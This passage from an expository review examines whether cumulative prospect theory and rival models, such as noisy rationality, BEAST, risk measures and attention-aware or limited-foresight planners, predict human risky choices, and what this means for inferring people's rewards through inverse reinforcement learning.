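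### Seventeen people in two mazes

The mazes are a better test because the researchers fitted each model to a player's choices in one maze and then used it to predict the same player's path through another. Each maze had two versions with identical walls but different rewards. Players could see both versions and knew they had a 95% chance of being in one and a 5% chance of being in the other. They had two minutes to reach one of two goals by a shortest route, which was too little time to calculate the best path exactly.

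For the 17 players overall, CPT gave the paths in the second maze a higher likelihood than the noisy-rational model did, and the difference was significant at the 5% level in a paired t-test. CPT's extra parameters couldn't guarantee this result, because a model that overfits the first maze tends to predict the second one badly. This is therefore the paper's best evidence that people's attitudes to risk carry over to new choices. However, both mazes used the same 95% and 5% probabilities, and CPT was compared only with a model that doesn't account for attitudes to risk.

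The paper describes two of the forks in the test maze. At one, 12 of the 17 players gave up a sure 2 points for a 5% chance of 25. At the other, one road gave 1.6 points with a 5% risk of losing 8.4 instead, and the safe road gave 0.9 points with a 5% chance of 1 instead. 15 players took the safe road, although its expected reward was lower. The table compares these forks with the towers, treating each choice in isolation and using zero as the reference point. The CPT values in the table again use the 1992 medians and don't come from Kwon and colleagues.

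| Options | Expected points | CPT value | Choice of the majority | Can concave utility explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 20 or 20% chance of 105 | 20 or 21 | 14.0 or 15.7 | Sure 20 (42 of 50) | Yes |
| Sure 2 or 5% chance of 25 | 2 or 1.25 | 1.84 or 2.24 | The gamble (12 of 17) | No |
| About 0.9, or 1.6 with a 5% risk of −8.4 | 0.91 or 1.10 | 0.92 or −0.43 | The safe road (15 of 17) | Yes |

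No concave utility curve that starts at zero can explain choosing a 5% chance of 25 points over a sure 2. Because the curve flattens out, 2 points are worth at least 8% (2/25) of what 25 points are worth, so a 5% chance of 25 is worth less than the sure 2. CPT can explain the choice because, with the median parameters, a 5% chance has a weight of about 13%. Tversky and Kahneman found the same risk-seeking for small chances of a gain in lottery-like gambles.

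Loss aversion can explain the choice of the safe road without probability weighting. A player who values points at face value but gives losses at least about 1.5 times as much weight as gains will avoid the road with the possible loss.

CPT can predict all three majorities with a single set of parameters, such as an exponent of 0.8 and a γ of 0.5, with λ and δ at their 1992 values. If people weight outcomes by their true probabilities, no power curve for gains can explain both the towers and the gamble on 25 points, because the exponent would have to be below 0.97 for one and above 1.19 for the other. A curve that first steepened and then flattened could explain both. The comparison also combines different people and different tasks, and a point in a maze may not be worth the same as a point for a tower.

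There were too few players to rely on the gamble alone. If all 17 had decided by coin toss, 12 or more would have gambled about 7% of the time. Players also had so little time that some may have chosen the 25 because it was the largest number on the screen. A much stronger test of probability weighting would give more players gambles with several small probabilities and compare CPT with expected utility on the results.

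Asking people how they feel about risk probably can't replace such experiments. *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments* (Suresh, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) studied the paths people would choose through a shop during the COVID-19 pandemic, when a quicker route could be riskier. Preferences ranged from risky and urgent to safe and relaxed, but people's own assessments of their attitudes to risk and urgency didn't correlate with the paths they preferred.

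### Real drivers at a roundabout

Surveys and games don't show whether CPT describes ordinary behaviour. *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2019) applied it to recordings of real traffic, using 67 encounters between a car entering a roundabout and one already in it. The entering driver could pass in front of the other car or yield to it. If she tried to pass and the other driver didn't give way, she would have to brake.

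They fitted the model in stages:

1. Use inverse reinforcement learning on stretches of driving without such a decision, to infer how much drivers care about speed, acceleration, smoothness and safety.
2. Calculate the best reward the driver could get by yielding, by passing when the other car gives way, and by trying to pass when it doesn't.
3. Estimate the probability that the other car gives way from the difference in the times at which the two cars would reach the crossing point.
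4. Fit the exponent α and the weighting parameter γ to the drivers' actual decisions.

The model predicted 95.45% of the test decisions correctly, compared with 81.82% for a simple rule based on the arrival times. These percentages correspond to 21 and 18 out of 22, so the difference may be as few as three decisions. A neural network's accuracy was 97% when one-second clips from the same encounter could appear in both training and test data, but fell to 65% when the researchers held out whole encounters. A model with few parameters therefore seems useful when data are scarce, but it doesn't have to be CPT.

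The fitted exponent was 0.98, which makes the value function almost a straight line, and γ was 0.67, close to the 1992 median of 0.61. Sun and colleagues took this γ to mean that drivers overestimate small probabilities. But nobody told the drivers any probabilities, and the model's probabilities came from a fixed formula. If that formula gave probabilities that were too extreme, the best-fitting γ could fall below 1 even if the drivers judged the risk perfectly. Also, the printed equation for passing takes the weight that belongs to the outcome where the other car doesn't yield and applies it to the outcome where it does. This may be a misprint, but if the program used the same equation, γ wouldn't have its usual meaning.

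Sun and colleagues didn't fit the model with γ fixed at 1, which would have shown whether probability weighting improved the predictions. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares CPT with expected utility for learning how people want a robot to move around them. In preliminary experiments, the CPT learner recovered rewards that led to much better behaviour, but the preferences came from simulated users who were sensitive to risk. The result shows what a designer could lose by ignoring risk sensitivity if people have it, but it can't show that real people follow CPT.

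### Another way to represent caution

Finance offers an alternative that needs neither a utility curve nor CPT. A risk measure turns an uncertain cost into a single number, and a cautious person chooses the option with the lowest number. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, use coherent risk measures, which must satisfy four conditions:

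- An option that never costs more than another, whatever happens, can't be riskier.
- Adding a fixed cost to every outcome raises the risk by that amount.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- Two uncertain costs together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks.

The best-known example is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. For the 80% chance of $130, the worst half of the outcomes is a 20% chance of nothing and a 30% chance of $130. Their average is $78, so someone who looks only at the worst half prefers a sure $100. Anyone who averages less than about the worst 87% of outcomes makes the same choice. If the share is 100%, CVaR is the expected value.

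Every coherent risk measure also equals the highest expected cost over some set of possible probabilities. It can therefore describe people who dislike not knowing the odds, as in an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. One urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, while another has 100 balls in unknown proportions. People prefer to draw from the first urn whether red or black wins $10. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can explain both choices, but a person would make both if she thought its share of red balls could be anything from 30% to 70% and assumed the worst for each bet. A bet on either colour would then be worth $3 to her with the second urn and $5 with the first. The CPT formulas fitted by Kwon and colleagues need one probability for each outcome, so they don't capture this kind of caution.

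Singh and colleagues tested their method on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Participants had to follow an erratic driver as closely as possible without colliding. The method inferred each person's risk attitude from about a minute of driving, and these attitudes ranged from nearly risk-neutral to highly risk-averse. It predicted behaviour better than a risk-neutral model, especially where a collision was possible. This supports including risk aversion in the model, but the study didn't compare the method with CPT.

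Coherent risk measures can explain the choice of the stable tower and the safe road in the maze, but not the gamble on 25 points if the set of probabilities includes the true ones, because an option then never looks better than its expected value. The second condition also implies that adding $70 to every outcome can't change which option is better, yet in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment this addition made people much less cautious.

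### Stopping early in the balloon game

*Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2019) found strong caution in another task and modelled it without CPT. Twenty-three students in Beijing each pumped up 30 balloons on a screen. Every pump added 10 points, which a student could collect at any time but lost if the balloon burst. The balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from 1 to 128, so the best plan was to stop after 64 pumps, but the students averaged only 29.

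That average slightly understates how many pumps they planned, because some balloons burst first. About 26% burst, which suggests they planned around 33 pumps on average. Someone who knew the odds and maximised the expected value of a power utility would stop at 33 if the exponent were about 0.35. An exponent of 0.88 would only lower the best stopping point to 60.

CPT's prediction is less clear because it depends on how a student frames the game. If she treats the whole plan as one gamble, CPT with the 1992 median parameters predicts about 79 pumps, because its probability weighting makes a small chance of a large prize attractive. If she decides pump by pump and counts the points already on the balloon as a possible loss, CPT with the same parameters predicts that she will stop after 16. The students' behaviour lies between these predictions, so it can't support CPT unless someone first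 establishes how they framed the game.

The students also didn't know the odds, so they may have stopped early because they misjudged when balloons burst. Liu and colleagues let the inferred reward depend on experience, such as whether a balloon had burst at the same point in the previous round. These past events had more influence on the more cautious half of the students, while the bolder half, who still averaged only 39 pumps, relied more on the current number of pumps. The bolder students were easier to predict, with an average log-likelihood per round of −0.89 on held-out data, compared with −1.40 for the cautious group. Liu and colleagues didn't compare these figures with any other model's, but their approach makes learning from experience a plausible alternative explanation for the caution.

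### A robot that might push the wrong way

In the final test, from *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), ten participants held a robot's handle and had half a second to reach a target. The robot would either help or push to the left, and a screen showed the probability of a push, from 10% to 90%. Before each movement, participants could relax or brace against a possible push. Bracing took effort because the researchers set the push at 80% of the force each person could comfortably sustain.

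Five people braced almost all the time. The other five braced more often as a push became more likely. They braced less than 10% of the time when the probability of a push was 10%, and in most cases more than 90% of the time when it was 90%. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a distorted perception of probability, broadly in line with CPT.

The noisy-rational model predicts the same pattern with no distortion. Suppose success is worth 1, failure −1, and bracing costs an effort of C. If the probability of a push is p, bracing is worth 2p − C more than relaxing, so

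P(brace) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ · (2p − C)))

With C = 1 and θ = 4, a person braces about 4% of the time when p is 10% and 96% of the time when it is 90%. She knows the probabilities exactly but rarely braces at 10% because it isn't worth the effort. The usual CPT weights would have the opposite effect, since they raise small probabilities and lower large ones.

The formula is also a logistic regression on p, which Lin and colleagues fitted for comparison with CPT. They found that it described the participants about as well as CPT did, with two parameters instead of four. In effect, noisy rationality with accurate probabilities did about as well as CPT. The estimates of CPT's weighting parameters also changed considerably with the starting values of the fit. Two of the five people who adjusted to the risk had a weighting curve with the opposite shape to the usual one.

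Lin and colleagues acknowledge these problems and don't claim that CPT is the best model for the task. The two groups differed most clearly in the estimated penalty they placed on effort, which was close to zero for those who always braced. One participant explained afterwards that they cared only about success and didn't mind the extra effort. That person could have judged the risk correctly and still had good reason to brace against an unlikely push.

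## Does it predict new choices better than its rivals?

CPT can match almost any single percentage, so a fairer test is to fit the model to one set of choices and then predict others. Parameters fitted to noise in the first set make those predictions worse. The mazes provided such a test, but with only 17 players. Psychologists and economists have run much larger tests, with thousands of problems and dozens of rival models.

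### How the competitions work

In a choice-prediction competition, the organisers publish people's choices in some problems, and teams build models to predict choices in new ones. The organisers release the new problems and results only after the deadline, so nobody can adjust a model to fit them. Ido Erev and colleagues ran such a competition in 2015 and described it in 2017. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports on the 2018 round, which used 270 problems: 150 from the earlier competition, 60 new ones for training and 60 for the final test.

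Each problem offered two gambles, and people chose between them 25 times. They got no feedback on the first five choices, but after each later choice they saw what both options had paid. The problems included 14 classic anomalies, such as the Allais paradox, and some problems left out the probabilities of one option.

Models predicted the share of people who would choose each option and were scored by mean squared error. If 70% choose an option and the model predicts 60%, the squared error is 0.01. Plonsky and colleagues also convert this score into an equivalent number of observations, which is how many people one would have to watch before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does.

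Twenty teams submitted models to a 2018 competition to predict people's choices. The winning model's predictions were about as accurate as those you could make by watching 24 other people face the same choices. The only model that used no behavioural theory came 16th, and its predictions were about as accurate as those you could make by watching 15 people.

The 2015 results show even more clearly how much theory helps when data are limited. The errors below come from *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019). The last column is the square root of the error, in percentage points. The last two models came after the competition.

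| Model | Mean squared error | Root-mean-square miss |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard machine-learning method, given only the gambles | 0.0552 | 23 |
| BEAST, the organisers' baseline | 0.0099 | 10 |
| Competition winner, a small extension of BEAST | 0.0088 | 9 |
| Machine learning given BEAST's predictions and components | 0.0070 | 8 |
| Neural network pretrained on BEAST | 0.0053 | 7 |

No model based on prospect theory reached the top ten.

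### What BEAST does differently

BEAST stands for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. It has no probability weights. Instead, it adds three things together for each option: an estimate of the expected value, the average of a few imagined outcomes, and random noise. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) gives the details. Each simulated person imagines between one and three outcomes and draws them in one of four ways. For the choice between a sure $100 and an 80% chance of $130, these work as follows:

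- Sampling with the true probabilities usually favours the gamble if the person imagines only one outcome, because it pays $130 four times out of five.
- Treating all outcomes as equally likely favours the sure $100, since the gamble then averages $65.
- Considering only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss also favours the sure $100, because the gamble can pay nothing.
- Assuming the worst outcome favours the sure $100 most strongly.

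The gamble's expected value is only $4 higher than the alternative's, so three of the four methods can produce the usual cautious choice without a curved utility function or distorted probabilities.

Plonsky and colleagues compared BEAST with CPT on choices with stated odds and no feedback, which should have suited CPT. They fitted two versions of CPT and two other models to 182 problems of this kind and predicted choices in 48 new ones. BEAST's parameters came from the full training data, including choices made after feedback.

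| Model | Mean squared error | Equivalent observations |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 15.2 |
| CPT with noisy choice | 0.0198 | 7.2 |
| Decision by sampling | 0.0434 | 3.2 |
| CPT without noise | 0.1406 | 1.0 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.6 |

(Decision by sampling assumes that people judge an amount by comparing it with others they remember. The priority heuristic compares the options one feature at a time.)

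CPT's error was about twice BEAST's, although CPT did better than the other classical models. Allowing for inconsistent choices removed 86% of CPT's error, but the noisy-rational model also allows for them. The comparison didn't include noisy rationality or expected utility, so we can't tell from it how much the parts specific to CPT contributed.

### How the ranking changes with more data

Because a test set of 48 or 60 problems is small, Bourgin and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk to collect 242,879 choices on 13,006 problems. Their dataset, choices13k, was the largest public one on risky choice at the time. BEAST's error varied widely across repeated samples from choices13k, each about as large as the 2018 training set. An average of only 16 people faced each problem, so part of any model's error is chance variation in the percentages it has to predict.

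Bourgin and colleagues used choices13k to test how much a theory helps a neural network to learn. They first trained a network to imitate BEAST on about 100,000 invented problems, which required no human data, and then trained it further on real choices. With 1% of the training set, or about 100 problems, the pretrained network had an error of 0.016, while a randomly initialized network had an error of 0.039. With the whole training set, the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947, so pretraining barely affected accuracy, although it still made learning faster. They leave open whether pretraining on prospect theory or expected utility would also have helped.

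In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) compared whole classes of theory on 9,831 of these problems. Earlier tests required researchers to choose a formula for the utility curve, so a theory could predict poorly just because the formula was wrong. Peterson and colleagues instead kept the rest of the theory fixed and had a neural network learn the best curve from the data. They then removed one restriction after another and measured the error on about 1,000 unseen problems.

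The models' ranking depended on the amount of data. With as few problems as earlier experiments had used, CPT predicted better than the 1979 version of prospect theory, and BEAST predicted best of all. With more data, the 1979 version predicted better than CPT. Learned curves overtook the classic formulas once about a fifth to a quarter of the data was used, and an unconstrained network eventually beat BEAST.

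| Model | Majority choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with a learned curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory with learned curve and weights | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |

Learned probability weights therefore improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, or about nine problems in 1,000. This is only the additional benefit of probability weighting, because the expected-utility model in this comparison already has a learned curve that treats gains and losses differently, which gives it something like loss aversion. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it ignores how far a prediction is from the true percentage. But the learned weights were closer to the true probabilities than is usual in applications of prospect theory, which Peterson and colleagues attribute partly to their broader range of problems. The classic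 studies concentrated on gambles that make the distortion easy to see.

### When the other option changes the value

The largest improvement came when the network allowed the value people place on one gamble to depend on the other. CPT doesn't allow this, because it values each gamble separately before comparing them.

Suppose a woman can have a sure $100 or a coin toss that pays $101 or $102. Both outcomes of the toss are better than $100, and almost anyone would notice. Under CPT with the 1992 median parameters, the toss's value is only 0.7 higher than that of the sure $100. With a rationality coefficient θ of 0.2 per unit of CPT value, the noisy choice rule predicts that she takes the toss just 54% of the time. Raising θ would fix this example but make the model too confident about harder choices with larger differences in value.

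Peterson and colleagues found that the classic models failed mainly in two places: such dominated options, and choices between likely losses and high uncertainty. They also found that letting the utility of an outcome depend on the other outcomes in the same gamble made little difference to predictions, but letting it depend on the outcomes in both gambles improved them a lot. Adding the probabilities of both gambles improved them only slightly more. So CPT mainly lacks a way for the alternatives to change how people value an outcome.

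The mixture of theories in the table is a simpler model with this feature. If one option dominates, the model predicts the same small rate of mistakes. Otherwise, it blends two utility curves, one symmetrical and one loss-averse, and separately blends two weighting functions, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that exaggerates small ones. Networks set the blends using features of both gambles, mainly the largest and smallest outcomes and how much the outcomes vary. The model needs less data than the unconstrained network and predicts about as well. If the model is right, a person can be loss-averse in one problem and not in another, and a single λ is an average over the problems she happened to face.

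An automated search for formulas supports the same conclusion. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) ran one on choices13k, and the search rediscovered both expected utility and prospect theory. Its version of prospect theory predicted 82.4% of majority choices, about the same as the version with learned curves. The best formula used curved utilities and probability weights but compared the options asymmetrically, counting only each option's advantages.

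### Combining theory with machine learning

More recent results indicate that theory remains useful even when data are plentiful, despite the success of the unconstrained network. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the competition paper, presents a model called BEAST-GB. It uses gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Its inputs are the description of the gambles, BEAST's prediction, and features based on BEAST's separate mechanisms.

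On two large datasets, BEAST-GB predicted more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. It also transferred well to experimental conditions it hadn't been trained on. BEAST on its own falls behind with this much data, so a theory can be valuable as an input even when it is too inaccurate to use alone. The input still has to be a good theory. In the early version of the paper, adding CPT's prediction to a random forest gave an error of 0.0190 on the 48 problems, hardly better than CPT alone, while adding BEAST's gave 0.0092.

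Centaur, by contrast, uses very little theory. Its developers, who introduced it in 2025, took a large language model and trained it further on people's responses in many psychology experiments, including choices13k and the 2018 competition. NOMIS Foundation's *The Computer Science of Human Decisions* repeats the developers' claims that such models can capture behaviour across a wide range of domains and help develop theories. The developers also report that training on human data made the model's internal representations more similar to human brain activity.

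A common criticism of such models is that they may predict choices without using the information people use. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) tests a related concern with simulated agents that chose repeatedly among four options. Given the past choices and rewards, a LLaMA language model assigned the correct next choice an average probability of about 68%. Without the rewards, it still assigned 62%, compared with 25% for guessing. (These are geometric means, calculated from the paper's log-likelihoods.) Networks could predict choices without the rewards even when the agents had no built-in tendency to repeat their choices, because past choices carry some information about the rewards that influenced them.

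The paper doesn't test Centaur, and it accepts that good prediction is useful in itself. For a robot that only has to stay out of someone's way, 62% might be nearly as good as 68%. But inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer what a person wants, and a model that ignores rewards can't do that, however well it predicts.

### What CPT is still good for

Most of these comparisons test how well models predict a group's average choices, but a robot has to predict one person's. The better models have a smaller lead when predicting individuals. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted their mixture of theories to individual participants, its average error on new decisions was 0.058, about 8% lower than the 0.063 for the best classic version of prospect theory.

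BEAST is also awkward to turn into an inverse model. According to *How Many Mechanisms?*, researchers fit one set of parameters to a whole population, then average over many simulated people. BEAST predicts what share will take the sure $100, but it has no parameter for how much an extra $30 is worth to a particular woman. CPT has one, along with separate parameters for losses and probabilities. A machine can estimate these for her from a few dozen well-chosen questions, though not always precisely.

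Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky try to make BEAST, one of the better models, easier to use. In *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model*, they rewrite it so that a program can learn its parameters from data by gradient descent, while people can still interpret them. Until such models can also infer rewards, there is a reasonable case for using CPT to summarize someone's choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) uses CPT this way to compare the choices of language models, and doesn't claim that its estimates reveal the mechanism behind a choice.

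### Learning the odds from experience

CPT's median parameters describe people who read the odds on a screen, but the woman driving to work knows how likely the bridge is to jam only from having crossed it.

Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev compared the two situations in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Some students read a description of each gamble, while others pressed buttons to see as many sample outcomes as they liked before making one choice that counted.

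| Choice | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4, or a sure 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of 32, or a sure 3 | 48% | 20% |

The first row is almost the same as the choice between a sure $100 and an 80% chance of $130. People who had read the odds mostly avoided the gamble, as CPT predicts, while people who had sampled its outcomes mostly took it. In both rows, the people who had sampled behaved as if they gave the rarer outcome, a 20% chance of nothing or a 10% chance of 32, less weight than its probability.

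A simple reason is that people take few samples. The students typically drew about 15 times in total, or roughly seven times per option. An outcome with a 10% probability has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven draws. Someone who hasn't seen the prize has no reason to gamble on it, so distorted weighting isn't needed to explain her choice.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. They found a robust gap between choices from description and choices from experience, and its size depended on the structure of the problem. Small samples were the main cause, but a gap remained even when the samples matched the true probabilities almost exactly. For choices between a risky and a safe option, they also found signs that people weight experienced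 and described probabilities differently.

Plonsky and colleagues note in their 2019 paper that feedback strongly affects choices even when the probabilities are stated, so that it adds no information for anyone who understands and believes the instructions. BEAST's developers designed it with this effect in mind. In a talk abstract, Plonsky adds that first choices tend to be idiosyncratic, while repeated choices with feedback are more stable and easier to predict. This is encouraging for inverse reinforcement learning, since most of its demonstrations come from people who have done a task many times.

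But it also means the published CPT parameters can make inference worse. Suppose the bridge route takes 20 minutes, with a 5% chance of a jam that adds an hour, and another road always takes 24. The bridge route averages 23 minutes, one less than the other road, and the woman takes it every day. A noisy-rational learner fits this behavior easily.

A learner that uses the 1992 weight for a 5% chance of a loss, about 0.11, treats the risk of a jam as 6.7 lost minutes to her, even without curvature in the value function, so it predicts that she will avoid the bridge. To explain why she crosses anyway, it has to infer that an hour in a jam bothers her no more than 36 minutes of ordinary driving. But she may hate jams and never have been in one. If she has crossed the bridge ten times, there is a 60% chance that she has never hit a jam there.

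A better learner would estimate the weights from choices people make after learning the odds from experience. The 1992 formula can underweight rare events if γ is above 1, but Kwon and colleagues excluded those values. Their participants had learned the odds from videos and may have underweighted the unstable tower's rare successes. That would help explain why the median parameters predicted the wrong choice.

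The learner would also need to track what the person has seen. Two people with the same preferences can take different roads if one has never been in a traffic jam and the other has been in three over ten crossings. Most inverse methods assume that both know the true probability of a jam.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

Some recent inverse models explain people's mistakes by limited planning rather than attitudes to risk. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes people add up rewards over the whole future. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) assume people look a limited number of steps ahead, and that this number changes with the situation.

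Their method learns one reward function and several policies that share it. Each policy counts rewards over a different number of steps, such as two or ten, and uses a learned estimate for everything after that. After training, the method fits another network that sets how much each policy contributes in a given state. A pedestrian might look only two steps ahead in the middle of the road and ten steps ahead on the pavement.

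The model was tested on people playing two real-time games, crossing a road and overtaking on a highway, with five possible actions at every moment. Each percentage is the share of players' actions that the model ranked first, in episodes it wasn't trained on.

| Task | People | Standard inverse model | With varying foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a road | 52 | 54.9% | 64.7% |
| Overtaking on a highway | 47 | 62.9% | 71.8% |

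Gains of nine or ten percentage points are large, and they come from predicting real people's actions in new situations, which most tests of CPT in sequential tasks don't do. The model was tested on new episodes from the same people, so the figures don't show how well it would predict a stranger. How far ahead each person looked was inferred rather than observed. This inferred depth correlated with self-reported anxiety in one task and with impulsivity in the other, which is some evidence that it measures something about the person.

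A model with a limited horizon can work on a very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a model of Google Maps users that learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. They believe it is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues note that a version with a ten-step horizon predicted routes at least as well as one with an infinite horizon.

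### Overlooking the ice

People can also plan badly because they overlook something. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates a driver who plans with only some of the objects on the road. Considering more objects gives a better plan but takes more effort, and the driver may also have a habit of noticing or ignoring certain kinds of object. Given the rewards, the inverse model infers these habits from the driver's routes.

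In one scenario, the car slips sideways on patches of ice with probability 0.4 and may hit a traffic cone or a parked car. A driver who tends to ignore ice drives straight over it, so she looks like someone who enjoys risk, even though she is cautious about the parked cars she does notice. A single weight for each probability can't describe her, because she ignores a 40% chance of slipping but might carefully avoid a smaller danger elsewhere.

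Banerjee and colleagues let a standard inverse model explain her behaviour by adding a reward for driving on ice between cones, changing how much she cared about the future, and increasing the noise in her choices. The best-fitting version still made noisier choices than she did, drove over different patches of ice and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The attention model fitted much better, as expected, because the same kind of model had produced the data.

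The method could also recover the habits of most simulated drivers. In the simpler simulation, a habit of ignoring parked cars was the hardest to recover. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that the simulated drivers usually paid attention to parked cars whatever their habit, so their routes contained little evidence of the habit. In a more realistic simulator, with ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, about 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver was enough to recover habits. The researchers haven't yet tested the method on people, and they leave inferring rewards and attention together to future work.

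## Can a person's values be separated from their attitude to risk?

Most methods that add psychology to the model start with a known reward, so they only have to infer how the person chooses. Kwon and colleagues knew how many points each tower was worth, and Banerjee and colleagues knew how bad it was to hit a parked car. Full inverse reinforcement learning has to infer both the reward and the attitude to risk from the same behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli give a good reason to separate the two, since a machine could then apply someone's attitude to risk to new tasks with different goals. But part of that attitude can't be separated from the reward by observing choices, however many there are.

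### Two descriptions of the same driver

Suppose the woman driving to work can arrive early, on time or late, and nobody knows how much she cares about each. Arriving on time is her reference point, so it counts as zero. Here are two descriptions of her, with all exponents set to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple:

| | Reward for early | Reward for late | Loss aversion λ | Felt value of late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
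| Loss-averse | 10 | −10 | 2.25 | −22.5 |
| Hates being late | 10 | −22.5 | 1 | −22.5 |

In CPT, rewards affect choices only through their felt values. These are the same in both rows, so both descriptions predict the same probability for every choice, whatever the rationality coefficient θ. Observing more commutes therefore wouldn't favour one description over the other.

The same is true of any curve. If πᵢ is the decision weight of outcome xᵢ, CPT gives a gamble the value

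V = Σ πᵢ · v(R(xᵢ))

Let R*(x) = v(R(x)) be a new reward. A person with reward R* and no curvature or loss aversion assigns each gamble the same value V as a person with reward R and value function v, so the two make the same choices. Choices without risk can't distinguish them either, because CPT applies v to sure outcomes too.

With money, modellers usually avoid the problem by setting reward equal to dollars and attributing any curvature to v. Lateness and embarrassment have no such natural scale. Whether she is loss-averse or hates being late matters when a machine acts for her. On a route with a 60% chance of arriving early and a 40% chance of arriving late, her expected reward is 2 if she is loss-averse and −3 if she hates being late, so a machine that maximised it would take the route only in the first case.

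### What changing the probabilities reveals

Probability weighting is easier to detect because its effect changes with the probability. Suppose a learner uses the true probabilities and ignores loss aversion. It then has to explain how strongly the woman avoids a risk of being late by adjusting the reward for lateness. With the 1992 weights for losses, it would infer these rewards:

| Chance of arriving late | Weight | Inferred reward for late |
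|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.040 | −90 |
| 10% | 0.170 | −38 |
| 50% | 0.454 | −20 |

If lateness means the same thing to her every morning, its value can't be −90 on quiet mornings and −20 on busy ones, so the changing estimate points to distorted weights. Correcting for them gives −22.5 in every row, but the learner still can't distinguish a value of −10 multiplied by 2.25 from a value of −22.5.

Even the weights can be inferred only from some kinds of gamble. If every gamble offers a single prize, squaring all the weights and felt values leaves the person's ranking of the gambles unchanged, so the ranking can't determine the weights or the values. Rankings of gambles with two different prizes can determine them, because CPT adds the weighted values together.

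In tasks with several steps, whether values can be separated from attitude to risk depends on whether the curve applies to the reward at each step or to the total. Chan and colleagues point out that applying a curve f at each step is equivalent to solving the ordinary problem with f(r) as the reward, so stepwise valuation has the same ambiguity as a single choice. A curve applied to the total reward can leave more evidence, but the modeller can infer the curve only by assuming that rewards add up. Suppose a woman prefers one concert ticket for certain to a coin toss for two tickets or none. If both tickets are worth the same to her, her utility curve must flatten out. But she may have nobody to take to the concert, so that a second ticket is worth less to her, which would also explain her choice.

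### An ambiguity that usually does no harm

Some ambiguity about rewards is familiar and mostly harmless. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem for people who follow the noisy-rational model exactly. Even with unlimited data, their behaviour determines the reward only up to changes of the form

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − d · E[Φ(s′)]

where Φ is any bounded function of the state, d is the discount factor and E averages over the possible next states s′. For example, setting Φ to 5 on the bridge and zero elsewhere is like charging the driver 5 to enter the bridge and paying her 5 when she leaves. Apart from discounting, which the formula corrects for, the two cancel out and her choices stay the same.

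The charge and the refund don't cancel for someone who is loss-averse at every step. With λ = 2.25 and a reference point of zero, a charge of 5 feels like −11.25 and the refund like 5, so she has a reason to avoid the bridge. Rewards that are interchangeable for a risk-neutral driver can therefore lead to different behaviour in a loss-averse one. A learner that knew her λ could use her choices to rule some of them out, but if it wrongly assumed she was risk-neutral, it would treat them all as equivalent.

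### Can simplicity settle the matter?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits a person's behaviour isn't enough to find out what she wants. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into behaviour and includes all her biases. A learning algorithm observes only the behaviour, p(R), so it has to infer both R and p from that, even if it has data on what she would do in every situation.

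Without assumptions about the planner, any reward is possible, because some planner turns that reward into the observed behaviour. Three explanations always fit:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour whatever the reward.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and she always succeeds.
- She hates everything she does, and she always picks the worst action by her own standards.

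A machine that inferred she wanted nothing would treat all actions as equally good, and one that inferred she hated everything she did would try to stop her. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that for any policy the machine follows, there is a possible reward for which its shortfall is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward. Any program that produces a pair fitting the behaviour can also produce the behaviour itself, by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines of code can then turn the behaviour into any of the three explanations, for example by defining a planner that ignores its input. In any reasonable programming language, all three are therefore nearly as short as the shortest program that fits, so a preference for simplicity doesn't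 rule them out.

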